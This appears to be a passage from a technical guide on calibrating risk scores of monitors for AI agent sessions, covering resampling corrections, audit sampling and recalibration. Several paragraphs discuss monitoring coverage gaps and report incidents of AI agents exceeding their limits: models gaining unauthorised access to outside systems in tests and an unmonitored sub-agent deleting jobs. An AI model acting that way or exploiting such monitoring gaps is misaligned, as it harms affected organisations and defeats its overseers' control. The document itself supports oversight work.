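In decision trees, the engineer can apply the correction to the counts in each leaf. For a leaf with f failures and h harmless cases, Weiss and Provost estimate the probability of failure as f/(f + oh), where o is the factor by which rebalancing raised the odds of failure. In trees they trained on balanced samples from 26 data sets, correcting the leaves reduced the error rate by 10.6% in relative terms and raised it on only one data set.

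All of these tests concern the distortion caused by sampling. The formula does nothing about a model's other errors, and Phelps and colleagues show how much those can matter. They simulated a million test cases with a base rate of about 0.22% and deliberately distorted the scores of a perfect undersampled model before correcting them:

| Distortion of the balanced scores | Total log loss after the formula |
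|---|---|
| None | 14,629 |
| Pushed towards 0.5 | 14,851 |
| Pushed towards 0 and 1 | 16,266 |

The overconfident model's corrected scores were worse than giving every case the average probability, which would have scored below 16,000. For example, a session that should score 0.9 on balanced data has a true risk of 0.9%. The overconfident model gives it 0.982, which the formula, with β = 1/999, converts to 5.2%. The model that pushes scores towards 0.5 gives it 0.72, which becomes 0.26%.

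Random errors did less damage. When Phelps and colleagues added moderate noise to the log-odds instead, the formula did about as well as the best method that learned its correction from 100,000 or a million labelled cases. They also tested the formula on real data, using a small neural network trained on a tenth of the negatives to identify a type of forest cover. The formula came close to the best learned correction, with a total log loss of 500 against 493. Platt scaling in its usual form, which learns an S-shaped curve, scored 523.

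### Rounded and saturated scores

Balancing pushes the risks that matter for escalation into a narrow range near 1. Keeping more harmless sessions leaves them more room:

| True probability of failure | Score with 1 harmless session per failure | Score with 25 harmless sessions per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.500 | 0.038 |
| 0.2% | 0.667 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.910 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.991 | 0.816 |
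| 50% | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| 90% | 0.9999 | 0.997 |

Suppose the company balances the classes fully and its logs store scores to two decimal places. A stored score of 0.99 could then mean any risk from 6% to 17%, and 1.00 could mean any risk from 17% to 100%. The formula would convert every 1.00 to a risk of 100%. Rounding hardly affects decisions at the 0.002 risk threshold, because the scores there are around 0.67. But a rule that stops an agent automatically at a 90% risk would be unreliable, because that risk corresponds to a score of 0.9999, which the logs would store as 1.00.

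Rounding also limits the corrected probabilities. Many neural networks run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose largest value below 1 is 255/256, or about 0.996. With β = 1/999, that score becomes 20% and the next available score, 1, becomes 100%, so no session can get a corrected probability in between. Subtracting 6.9 from the network's log-odds before converting them to a probability in a more precise format avoids this gap.

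Forests have a coarser version of this problem. If 100 fully grown trees each vote "failure" or "harmless", a session with 99 votes for failure has a corrected probability of 9%, and one with 100 votes has a corrected probability of 100%. Storing more decimal places doesn't help, because no vote count falls between 99 and 100.

A single leaf can also saturate. If it contains three failures and no harmless sessions, Weiss and Provost's basic formula gives a probability of 1 whatever the sampling rate was. Their smoothed version adds one case to each class, but it adds the extra harmless case after scaling up the real ones, which gives 4/5 = 0.8. Adding that case before scaling gives odds of 4 to 1, which the formula reduces to 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%.

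The lower figure is more plausible for the monitor. When the engineer keeps 1 in 999 harmless sessions, a leaf that would have held 500 of them in the full log has about a 61% chance of containing none in the sample. The order matters less when the factor is small, and the factor was at most about 25 in Weiss and Provost's balanced samples.

### A failed correction after SMOTE

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports a case in which the formula did not help. Liu trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on five public data sets, using five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds. The main measure was the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins of equal width and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each, weighted by the number of cases. These are the averages over both kinds of model:

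| Data set | Cases | Rare class | Unaltered | Class weights | Oversampling | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pima | 768 | 34.9% | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.151 |
| credit-g | 1,000 | 30.0% | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.181 |
| phoneme | 5,404 | 29.3% | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| adult | 8,000 | 23.9% | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
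| yeast_ml8 | 2,417 | 1.4% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.395 |

The error of 0.395 stands out. The yeast data contain only 34 rare cases, so undersampling left about 50 training cases in each fold. Liu attributes the error more to the small training set than to the changed base rate, citing a control experiment in which a forest trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size had an error of 0.397. But drawing such a subsample is undersampling, so the control repeats the original procedure and can't separate the two causes.

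The changed base rate explains the error of 0.395 better than the tiny training set does. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a score of about 0.5, for an error of 0.486. Liu's plot for these data shows predictions far above the observed frequencies, so an error of 0.395 implies an average score of about 0.41. Balancing multiplied the odds by about 70, and dividing them by 70 turns a score of 0.41 into 0.01, close to the true base rate of 0.014. A tiny training set explains poor ranking and noisy scores, but with the natural class balance it would not produce an average score of 0.41. The formula might therefore have removed most of the error, but Liu did not try it on the undersampled models.

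Liu tried this correction on gradient boosting after SMOTE. The average calibration error went from 0.090 to 0.096, not a significant change, and on the adult data it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that the correction didn't help because SMOTE also changes what the rare cases look like, which a formula for the base rate can't undo. SMOTE does have this effect, but the other results point to a different explanation, that the models' predictions may never have shifted to the balanced base rate.

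All four methods aimed for equal classes, so if each had taken full effect, they would have raised the scores by similar amounts. On the adult data, undersampling raised the error from 0.022 to 0.123, while SMOTE raised it only to 0.024. On the yeast data, the contrast was even greater. Plain oversampling and class weights don't change what the rare cases look like, yet they barely changed the error on that data either. Fully grown trees hardly respond to copied cases, and boosting can fit a small training set so closely that the weights lose much of their influence. If the scores never rose, applying the formula pushes them too low, which would explain why the error on the adult data more than doubled.

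Both explanations can be partly right for SMOTE. Liu converted categories into columns of zeros and ones before resampling, so SMOTE's interpolation creates values like 0.4 that no real case has. Trees can learn to recognise synthetic cases by these values and leave their predictions for real cases almost unchanged. SMOTE would then distort the rare class, as Liu argues, and fail to raise the scores because of that distortion.

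Applying the formula to the models with plain oversampling or class weights would help decide between the explanations. It should work for those models if the changed appearance of the rare cases is the whole problem, but make them worse if their predictions never shifted to the balanced base rate. Liu did not run this test, but the clinical studies found an oversampled boosting model with less than a third of the predicted shift, and oversampled forests that understated risk after correction.

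Learning the correction from labelled data worked much better. Liu set aside 30% of each training set and used it to fit either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which learns a rising step function. The average error of the SMOTE models fell from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression, both below the 0.052 of the unaltered models. But Liu did not recalibrate the unaltered models, so this comparison is not evidence for using SMOTE first.

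SMOTE alone raised the AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but with Platt scaling added it was 0.848, so the recalibrated models lost the whole gain. Some of that loss came from training on fewer cases. Liu describes the loss in ranking performance as negligible because the recalibrated models' AUC was close to that of the unaltered models.

Undersampling is a better choice than SMOTE or oversampling for an engineer who has a large log and will correct the scores, because its effect on the odds is the most predictable. Liu recommends SMOTE or oversampling over aggressive undersampling when classes are very unequal, which is reasonable advice for someone who will use the raw scores.

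### When to trust the formula

The formula is a good first choice when all of the following hold:

- The engineer discarded real harmless cases at random, and recorded the rate for each type of session that had its own.
- The model trained on log loss or another proper loss. Focal loss and SMOTE need a different correction.
- The correction covers every step that changed the class balance, including any weights that the training software applies by default, and nobody has already applied it.
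- The scores have enough precision near 1, or the log-odds are still available.
- The model was reasonably calibrated on held-out data with the same balance as its training data. An overconfident model will stay overconfident after the correction.

Correcting for class weights or copied failures requires more caution, especially with deep trees, long boosting runs and neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. The engineer can check whether the weights or copies shifted the scores by scoring a random sample of sessions from the original log that the model has not trained on. For a million such sessions, the raw scores of a balanced model like Monitor B add up to about 200,000. If the raw scores already add up to about 1,000, they need no correction.

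With Monitor A, applying the formula anyway would cut the expected number of failures from 1,000 to about 1. No session would reach the 0.002 threshold, so the company would review nothing. The expected calibration error would still be only 0.001, because nearly all sessions are harmless.

A more revealing check is to compare the sum of the corrected probabilities with the number of failures in the sample. Even a random sample of 10,000 sessions with about 10 failures is enough to expose a mistake of this size. It is also a warning sign if reviewers find far more failures among the top-ranked sessions than the probabilities predict, such as 40 in the top 100 when the corrected probabilities add up to less than one. If either check shows a mismatch, the engineer should discard the nominal factor and estimate the shift from labelled sessions.

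## Getting labels and a base rate from deployment

Most companies get their labels from escalation. Reviewers look only at the sessions that score above the threshold and record what happened in them. This causes verification bias, a term from studies of diagnostic tests, where patients who test positive are more likely to have the examination that determines whether they are ill.

With Monitor A and a threshold of 0.002, reviewers label 20,000 of the million sessions and find 780 failures. They miss the 220 failures in the low group. If the company uses the share of failures among its labels as the base rate, it gets 3.9%, which is 39 times the true rate of 0.1%. If it counts every unreviewed session as harmless, it gets 0.078%, which is 22% too low, and the monitor appears to catch every failure when it catches 78%.

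When the company trains its next monitor on labels that count unreviewed sessions as harmless, the new monitor scores sessions like the 220 hidden failures even lower, and reviewers become even less likely to see them.

Labels from escalated sessions are still useful above the threshold. If escalation depends only on the score, the 2% failure rate reviewers find in the middle group is a fair estimate for that group, but it doesn't measure the rate among sessions with lower scores.

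Failures found in other ways, such as through customer complaints, only partly fill the gap. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Monitor A might catch every failure that customers complain about and still miss 22% of all failures.

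### Sampling at every score level

The remedy is to review some sessions at every score level, chosen at random, and to record each session's chance of selection. Let rᵢ be that chance for session i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the reviewers find a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of failures among all sessions is the sum over the reviewed ones:

estimated failures = Σ yᵢ/rᵢ

A failure with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 failures if it is selected and as none if it isn't, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore right on average if every session has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

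Suppose the company keeps reviewing everything above the threshold and adds a random audit of 1% of the low group:

| Group | Chance of review | Reviews | Expected failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 1,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Middle | 100% | 19,000 | 380 | 1 | 380 |
| Low | 1% | 9,800 | 2.2 | 100 | 220 |

If sessions enter the audit independently, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − rᵢ)/rᵢ over all failures, found or not. The 780 failures above the threshold add nothing, because reviewers are certain to see them. Each of the other 220 adds 99, so the variance is 21,780 and the standard deviation is about 148. The estimate is about as precise as one based on 46 failures from a purely random sample, even though the reviewers have found 782.

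In practice the audit finds a whole number of failures. Two would give an estimate of 980, and three would give 1,080. If it finds none, which has an 11% chance of happening, the estimate is 780. The usual standard error formula uses only the failures found, so it then gives a standard error of zero, which is not credible.

At $20 per review, the audit costs $196,000 and catches about two failures, worth about $22,000 in total. It loses money as escalation, so it is worth running only if the information justifies the rest of the cost. Auditing 0.1% instead would cost $19,600 but raise the standard deviation to 469.

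If a company has no reviews yet and can label 10,000 sessions, the variance of its estimate is lowest when it samples each group at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the group's sessions that are failures. For Monitor A, this gives about 275 sessions from the high group, 1,492 from the middle group and 8,233 from the low group. The low group has the lowest sampling rate but gets most of the labels because it is so large. The standard deviation is 176, compared with 314 for 10,000 sessions drawn at random from the whole log. Random sampling would need about 31,000 labels to reach 176.

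This calculation relies on the monitor's own probabilities, which the audit is supposed to check. If the monitor gives a new kind of failure a probability near zero, the rule will hardly ever sample it. A minimum sampling rate protects against this and, if set at 1 in 1,000, keeps every session's weight at or below 1,000.

Recording each session's chance of selection next to its label is as important as the draw itself, because the rates will change over time and nobody will remember them. If a session can enter by two independent routes, with chances r and s, its combined chance is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − s). Weighting sessions by the inverse of their selection chance also makes other averages representative, such as the log loss of a new monitor. Reviewers might skim sessions they know come from the audit, so it helps if they can't tell which ones do.

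### How many labels rare failures need

If a random sample of n sessions contains no failures, the true rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below

3/n

If an audit of 9,800 low-scoring sessions finds no failures, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as about 0.0003, or 300 failures in the whole group. So in the unlucky case above, the total could be anywhere from 780 to about 1,080.

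Measuring a rate takes many more labels than bounding it. When failures are rare, the relative error of an estimate from random labels is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures found:

| Random labels | Expected failures at 1 in 1,000 | Relative standard deviation | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 58% | $60,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | $200,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | $2 million |

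Reviewers can find 100 failures by labelling only 250 sessions from the high group, but the monitor already detects those failures. Finding 100 in the low group would take about 445,000 labels, nearly half of the group.

The company rarely needs that precision. It mainly needs to know whether the low group's failure rate is below the escalation threshold of 0.002. Finding no failures in 1,500 random sessions would establish this with 95% confidence, since 3/1,500 = 0.002, but a group with Monitor A's true rate of 0.00022 would pass that test only about 71% of the time. The larger audit is more dependable. Its two failures in 9,800 sessions put the upper bound at about 0.00064, well below the threshold. This bound applies to the group's average, however, so the group could still contain a small cluster of dangerous sessions.

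### Sampling rates at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own internal use of AI. Part of that is offline monitoring, in which a model reads transcripts after the agents have finished. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that goes through the document from a security point of view, lists how much of each kind of traffic the monitors read. The last two columns below work out what such rates would mean for counting failures:

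| Traffic | Share read | If the sample has one failure, 95% range for the true number | If it has none, 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking outputs from common agent software | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 1 to 19 | 10 |
| Other extended-thinking outputs with signs of tool use | 5% | 1 to 109 | 58 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 13 to 2,800 | 1,500 |
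| Everything else | 0.02% | 130 to 28,000 | 15,000 |

One failure found by sampling 0.2% of traffic represents about 500 failures, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 2,800. This range assumes that the sampling is random and that the monitor detects every failure in the sample. For the traffic sampled at 0.02%, the blog post describes the coverage as inconsistent, so the weight of 5,000 is itself doubtful.

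Reviewing more of the riskier traffic is sensible, and a low rate on the rest is much better than none. But the percentages describe how much traffic a model reviews, and humans see far less. According to the blog post, a further automated step filters out false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers. A failure that the monitor reviews but doesn't flag never reaches them, which is verification bias again. GovAI makes a related complaint that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts, but not how many of these pass the later filters and reach a person.

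An engineer could turn such a system into a proper audit by sending reviewers a few unflagged transcripts at random. An unflagged transcript's chance of review is the chance that the monitor reads it times the chance that it is then sent to a reviewer. If the monitor reads 0.2% of the traffic and reviewers see 1% of the transcripts it reads but doesn't flag, that chance is 1 in 50,000, so each unflagged failure they find counts as 50,000. The engineer would need a very large log to learn much at that rate.

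Anthropic's main aim may be to detect at least one harmful attempt rather than to estimate a total. According to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, one of the report's arguments is that a model that caused harm would probably try many times, many attempts would fall on monitored traffic, and the company would probably detect at least one. The strength of this argument depends heavily on where the attempts happen. If 25% of traffic is sampled independently, there is a 94% chance that the monitor receives at least one of ten attempts. At 0.2%, the chance is 2%, and it takes about 350 attempts to reach 50% and 1,500 to reach 95%. These figures cover only sampling, and the monitor could still fail to flag an attempt it receives.

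Recent incidents were much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the number of evaluation runs involved at 141,006, which would make the rate about 1 in 47,000. A 0.2% sample of those runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of the three incidents.

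Some traffic had no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for that. In an incident described in the blog post, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by offline monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents that were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which people noticed because the jobs were gone. In a separate lapse, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one setting disabled both the blocking classifiers and the logging of what they would have flagged. Anthropic could partly make up for this later by searching the transcripts it had kept.

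The rates are probably already out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, says the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### Estimating a new base rate without labels

An audit takes time and money, and the base rate may change before it is finished. Several methods estimate the new rate from unlabelled scores alone. They assume prior shift, meaning that failures become more or less common but the characteristics of failures and of harmless sessions stay the same.

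Suppose failures double to 2,000 per million sessions. Under prior shift, 40% of them still fall in Monitor A's high group, 38% in the middle group and 22% in the low group, and the harmless sessions also divide as before. The company sees only the sizes of the groups:

| Group | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1,399 |
| Middle | 19,000 | 19,361 |
| Low | 980,000 | 979,240 |

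Adding up the monitor's probabilities gives 1,167 failures. That is too low, because each probability still assumes the old base rate.

Saerens and colleagues published the best-known solution in 2002, an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, set it out for any number of classes. For a monitor with two, it works like this:

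1. Start with the old base rate as the guess for the new one.
2. Correct every session's probability from the old base rate to the current guess, using the same odds formula as for a known sampling rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new sessions. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the example, the algorithm guesses 1,167 failures after one round, 1,319 after two, 1,453 after three, 1,907 after ten and 1,994 after twenty. The guess rises because the high group is larger than a low base rate would produce, and each round uses the previous guess to account for a little more of the excess. The algorithm settles on the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely.

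If the monitor's behaviour on failures and on harmless sessions is known exactly, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 91 failures. Getting the same precision by labelling randomly chosen sessions would take about 240,000 labels and cost $4.8 million. But the company knows the monitor's behaviour only from a limited number of old labels, which adds error that no amount of new unlabelled data removes.

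The "old base rate" in step 1 has to be the base rate that the scores reflect, which is 0.001 for Monitor A but 0.5 for the raw scores of a fully balanced monitor. The scores also have to be calibrated. Sipka and colleagues cite work showing that temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's log-odds by one number, does not calibrate scores well enough for EM, and that also adding a constant for each class makes EM much more reliable.

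Confusion-matrix methods use only the monitor's decisions. Let a be the share of failures it escalates, b the share of harmless sessions it escalates, and e the share of all new sessions it escalates. If the new base rate is π, then e = aπ + b(1 − π), so

π = (e − b)/(a − b)

For Monitor A, a is 0.78 and b is 0.01924. This month it escalates 2.076% of sessions, which gives a base rate of 0.002. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues proposed a version that estimates the ratio of new to old frequency for each class and retrains the classifier with those ratios as weights. Here the ratios are 2 for failures and 0.999 for harmless sessions. The method needs only decisions, so it works with uncalibrated scores.

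The formula can give impossible answers when a, b or e is slightly wrong. Sipka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each of two classes and assigns every new case to the same class. The formula then gives class frequencies of 4/3 and −1/3. They propose choosing the most likely frequencies among those that aren't negative. In their image classification tests, this usually did better than earlier methods, including EM with the improved calibration. With two classes, though, it only replaces a negative base rate with zero, which doesn't help a company that knows its agents sometimes fail.

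Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, adapts the idea to a continuous stream of cases. As the base rate changes, the system updates only the threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a session's features are among failures than among harmless sessions. With the running example's costs, a session should go to review when its ratio exceeds 2.0, or 1.0 if the base rate doubles. Alsulaimawi estimates the current base rate from the system's own confident classifications and proves that, under certain conditions, the extra loss from not knowing the true rate grows slowly. In simulated shifts, the method had better F1 scores than competing methods.

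Confident classifications may be scarce when failures are rare. If "confident" meant a probability above 0.5, Monitor A would count no failures, because its highest probability is 0.40, and the estimated base rate would drift towards zero.

### When failures or harmless sessions change

Prior shift is a reasonable assumption when a disease spreads and its symptoms stay the same, which is one of Sipka and colleagues' examples. It is much less safe for AI agents. A new agent model might work in longer sessions or run more commands, so its harmless sessions look different. A new kind of misuse changes what failures look like. Here is what the two estimators give for Monitor A in each case:

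| What changed | True failures per million | Confusion-matrix estimate | EM estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures doubled but look the same | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A new agent model moves 1,000 harmless sessions from the low group to the middle group | 1,000 | 2,310 | 1,120 |
| A new kind of misuse adds 1,000 failures, all in the low group | 2,000 | 975 | 1,000 |

With the new agent model, only 0.1% of harmless sessions have moved, yet the confusion-matrix estimate more than doubles. There are so many harmless sessions that a tiny change in how they score looks like a large increase in failures. EM does better here because it takes into account that the high group hasn't grown. If the 1,000 sessions had moved to the high group instead, EM would give about 3,300. A large disagreement between the two methods is a useful sign that something other than the base rate has changed.

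The new misuse is the worse problem. It changes the size of each group by fewer than 20 sessions, far less than normal random variation, so no analysis of these scores could detect it. The EM estimate stays near its usual level even though the true number of failures has doubled. A 1% audit of the low group should reveal the change, because it would be expected to find about 12 failures instead of 2.

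The unlabelled estimates are therefore best used as an alarm between audits. If they jump, the company can bring the next audit forward, but it should wait for that audit's labels before changing its probabilities. Acting on the EM estimate before then is more defensible where the tasks, users and agent model have clearly stayed the same. When a new agent model arrives, the old values of a and b may no longer hold, and fresh labels from the new model's sessions are more useful than a long history from the old one.

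### Errors in the labels

So far we have assumed that the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they recognise 80% of failures and wrongly label 1% of harmless sessions as failures, which would be respectable for a difficult judgement about a long transcript. A random sample of 10,000 sessions contains about 10 failures. The reviewers find about 8 of them and also mislabel about 100 harmless sessions. The apparent base rate is 1.08%, almost 11 times the true rate.

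The confusion-matrix formula can correct this in principle, using the reviewers' true-positive and false-positive rates in place of the monitor's. Here (0.01079 − 0.01)/(0.8 − 0.01) gives the correct base rate, 0.001. But the company has to know the reviewers' false-positive rate almost exactly. If it believes the rate is 0.9% when it is actually 1%, the corrected base rate is 0.0023, and if it believes the rate is 1.1%, the result is negative.

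Weighting magnifies the effect of false positives on the estimate. In the audit of 9,800 low-scoring sessions, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% produces about 9.8 false failures on average. At a weight of 100 each, they add about 980 failures to the estimate, more than four times the 220 real failures in the group.

Checking every reported failure again is a cheap remedy because there are so few of them. The random sample of 10,000 cost $200,000 to label, and a second review of the 108 reported failures costs about $2,160. If the second reviewer has the same error rates and works independently, only about one false failure remains. The second review also rejects 2 of the 8 real failures, however, so someone more experienced should settle the disagreements. A language model checking its own labels is not an independent reviewer, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

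Real searches also produce many false leads. After the lapse with the disabled bioweapon classifiers, Anthropic had a model search the retained transcripts. It flagged 62 transcripts that weren't from the company's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and none showed concerning misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a separate sweep of 481 million transcripts that flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Treating those flags as labels would have put the base rate at about 2%.

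Missed failures are harder to deal with. After the random sample, about 2 real failures remain among nearly 9,900 sessions that reviewers called harmless, and finding them would mean reviewing almost everything again. The company can instead mix known failures into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers recognise 80 of 100 planted cases, their detection rate is about 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the company can correct the total by dividing the number of confirmed failures by 0.8. The planted cases have to be as hard to recognise as real ones, because obvious cases would inflate the estimated detection rate, just as testing on obvious misbehaviour overstates a monitor's performance.

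Some sessions can't be labelled with confidence. Anthropic believes that the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Reviewers should be able to answer "cannot tell", and the company can then calculate the base rate twice, once counting those sessions as failures and once counting them as harmless. In a low group audited at 1%, each undecided session widens the range of estimated failures by 100.

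## Recalibrating on held-out data with few failures

With labelled sessions from deployment, the company can measure how far off its monitor's probabilities are instead of relying on a nominal sampling factor. It can then recalibrate the monitor by using those labels to fit a map from scores to probabilities. The number of failures limits how detailed that map can be. A random sample of 40,000 sessions may contain only 40 failures, and adding more harmless sessions barely improves the estimates.

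### Five recalibration methods

In this table, s is the monitor's score and z is its log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)]:

| Method | Calibrated log-odds | Quantities to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept-only adjustment | z + b | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | z/T | 1 |
| Platt scaling | az + b | 2 |
| Beta calibration | a ln s − c ln(1 − s) + b | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | One per step |

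Intercept-only adjustment shifts every session's log-odds by the same amount. The engineer fits a logistic regression in which the model's log-odds, z, have a fixed coefficient of 1, so the only unknown is the intercept, b. Temperature scaling stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and Platt scaling can both rescale and shift them.

Platt designed his method for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena* that some software, including scikit-learn, applies it to probabilities, fitting *a·s* + *b* to the probability *s*. Phelps and colleagues prove that this version can't calibrate a model that has learned an undersampled data set perfectly. For such a model, the right correction after full balancing is *z* − 6.9, where *z* is the log-odds of *s*, and this is a straight line in *z* but not in *s*. Between scores of 0.99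 and 0.9999, the true log-odds rise by 4.6 while *s* rises by less than 0.01. Converting scores to log-odds before fitting fixes this problem.

Beta calibration adds a third parameter, c. If the scores are already corrected for the base rate, most are tiny and ln(1 − s) is close to zero, so only the few highest-scoring sessions affect c. For the other sessions, the method behaves much like Platt scaling.

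Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and starts with each as its own step. Whenever a step has a higher share of failures than the next one up, the algorithm merges them and uses their combined share. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that n labelled cases can produce at most about 0.88n^(2/3) different values, or roughly 1,030 for 40,000 cases. The limit is much lower when failures are rare, because every step above zero needs at least one failure, so 40 failures allow at most 41 values.

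### Why temperature scaling cannot repair a shifted base rate

A fully balanced monitor gives a session with a 0.1% risk a score of 0.5, or log-odds of 0. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, so that score stays at 0.5 and every other score stays on its original side of 0.5.

For Monitor B, the temperature with the lowest log loss is about 0.47. It lowers the low group's probability from 0.183 to 0.041, but it raises the middle group's from 0.953 to 0.998, although only 2% of those sessions are failures. The probabilities then add up to about 60,000 failures instead of 1,000. An intercept of −6.9 would correct the probabilities for all three groups.

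In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) found the same obstacle when asking 11 language models for their confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. If a model always states a confidence above one half but gets fewer than half of its answers right, no temperature can calibrate it. For a small Gemma model answering science questions, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, a 2026 audit of a customer churn benchmark, reports a similar failure for class-weighted tree ensembles.

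Temperature scaling still helps reduce overconfidence. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on a set of items, about half of which were harmful. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But one model flagged 85% of the harmless items, and temperature scaling could lower its confidence in those flags but not remove them.

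A company with a balanced test set like Hu's can combine the two corrections by first dividing the log-odds by the temperature fitted on balanced data, then subtracting 6.9 to adjust for the real base rate. Scores then spread or contract around a risk of 0.1% instead of 50%.

### A case with 40 failures

Suppose the company trained a monitor with class weights and divided its odds by the nominal factor. The weights had not taken full effect, so this correction went too far, and the true odds are exactly twice the corrected odds. The company doesn't know that. It labels 40,000 random sessions, at a cost of $800,000, and finds 40 failures where the corrected scores add up to only 22. To keep the arithmetic visible, the monitor in this invented case gives only six different scores:

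| Corrected score | Sessions | Failures found | True probability | Intercept-only | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 25,000 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.000056 | 0.000065 | 0 |
| 0.0002 | 10,000 | 6 | 0.0004 | 0.00037 | 0.00041 | 0.0006 |
| 0.001 | 3,500 | 8 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.0040 | 0.0037 | 0.0039 | 0.0022 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 9 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
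| 0.1 | 100 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Intercept-only adjustment estimates b = 0.63, which multiplies the odds by 1.87. The standard error of b is about 0.16, close to 1/√40, so the 95% interval for the multiplier is 1.4 to 2.6. This interval excludes 1, which shows that the nominal correction was wrong.

Platt scaling estimates a slope of 0.97, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.10. With these data, we would very probably detect a true slope of 0.7, but we can't distinguish 0.97 from 1, so the slight difference between the two columns is noise.

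Temperature scaling corrects even this small shift poorly. The best temperature, 1.12, triples the lowest score to 0.00009 but raises the highest only from 0.1 to 0.12.

Isotonic regression is roughly accurate in the middle of the table. It merges the groups at 0.001 and 0.002 because the higher-scoring group happened to have a slightly lower failure rate, which removes a real twofold difference in risk.

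The zero in the first row is more dangerous. A group of 25,000 sessions with a true risk of 0.00006 has a 22% chance of containing no failures. If a failure in one of these sessions would cost $1 million and a review costs $20, the company should review any session with a risk above 0.00002, which includes all of these. If it relied on the estimate of 0, it would review none of them, however much a failure cost.

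With a continuous score, such zeros are almost unavoidable. Every session that scores below the lowest-scoring failure in the sample gets a probability of 0. A future failure has a 1 in 41 chance of scoring lower than all 40 failures in the sample, so in a million sessions with 1,000 failures, isotonic regression would give about 24 of the failures a probability of 0. At the other end, if the highest-scoring labelled session is a failure, sessions that score above it get a probability of 1. Phelps and colleagues had to replace exact zeros and ones with 0.00001 and 0.99999 before they could calculate log loss. A floor like this prevents infinite losses, but its value is a guess about the risk.

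### The order of work

With intercept-only adjustment or Platt scaling on log-odds, applying the known sampling correction first doesn't change the final probabilities, because b absorbs any constant. It is still worth doing, because b = 0 and a = 1 then mean that no further change is necessary. The engineer can test for a remaining error against those values and, when data are scarce, pull the estimates towards them. If the sampling rate differed between types of session, a single b couldn't replace the known correction.

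A sensible procedure is:

1. Apply the known correction for sampling or weights.
2. Compare the sum of the corrected probabilities with the number of failures found. In the example, 22 expected failures would vary by about 5 from sample to sample, so 40 is a clear mismatch. If the sum had been 35, the engineer could leave the monitor alone.
3. If there is a mismatch, fit the intercept.
4. Add a slope if its interval excludes 1, or if it clearly lowers the log loss on other labelled sessions.
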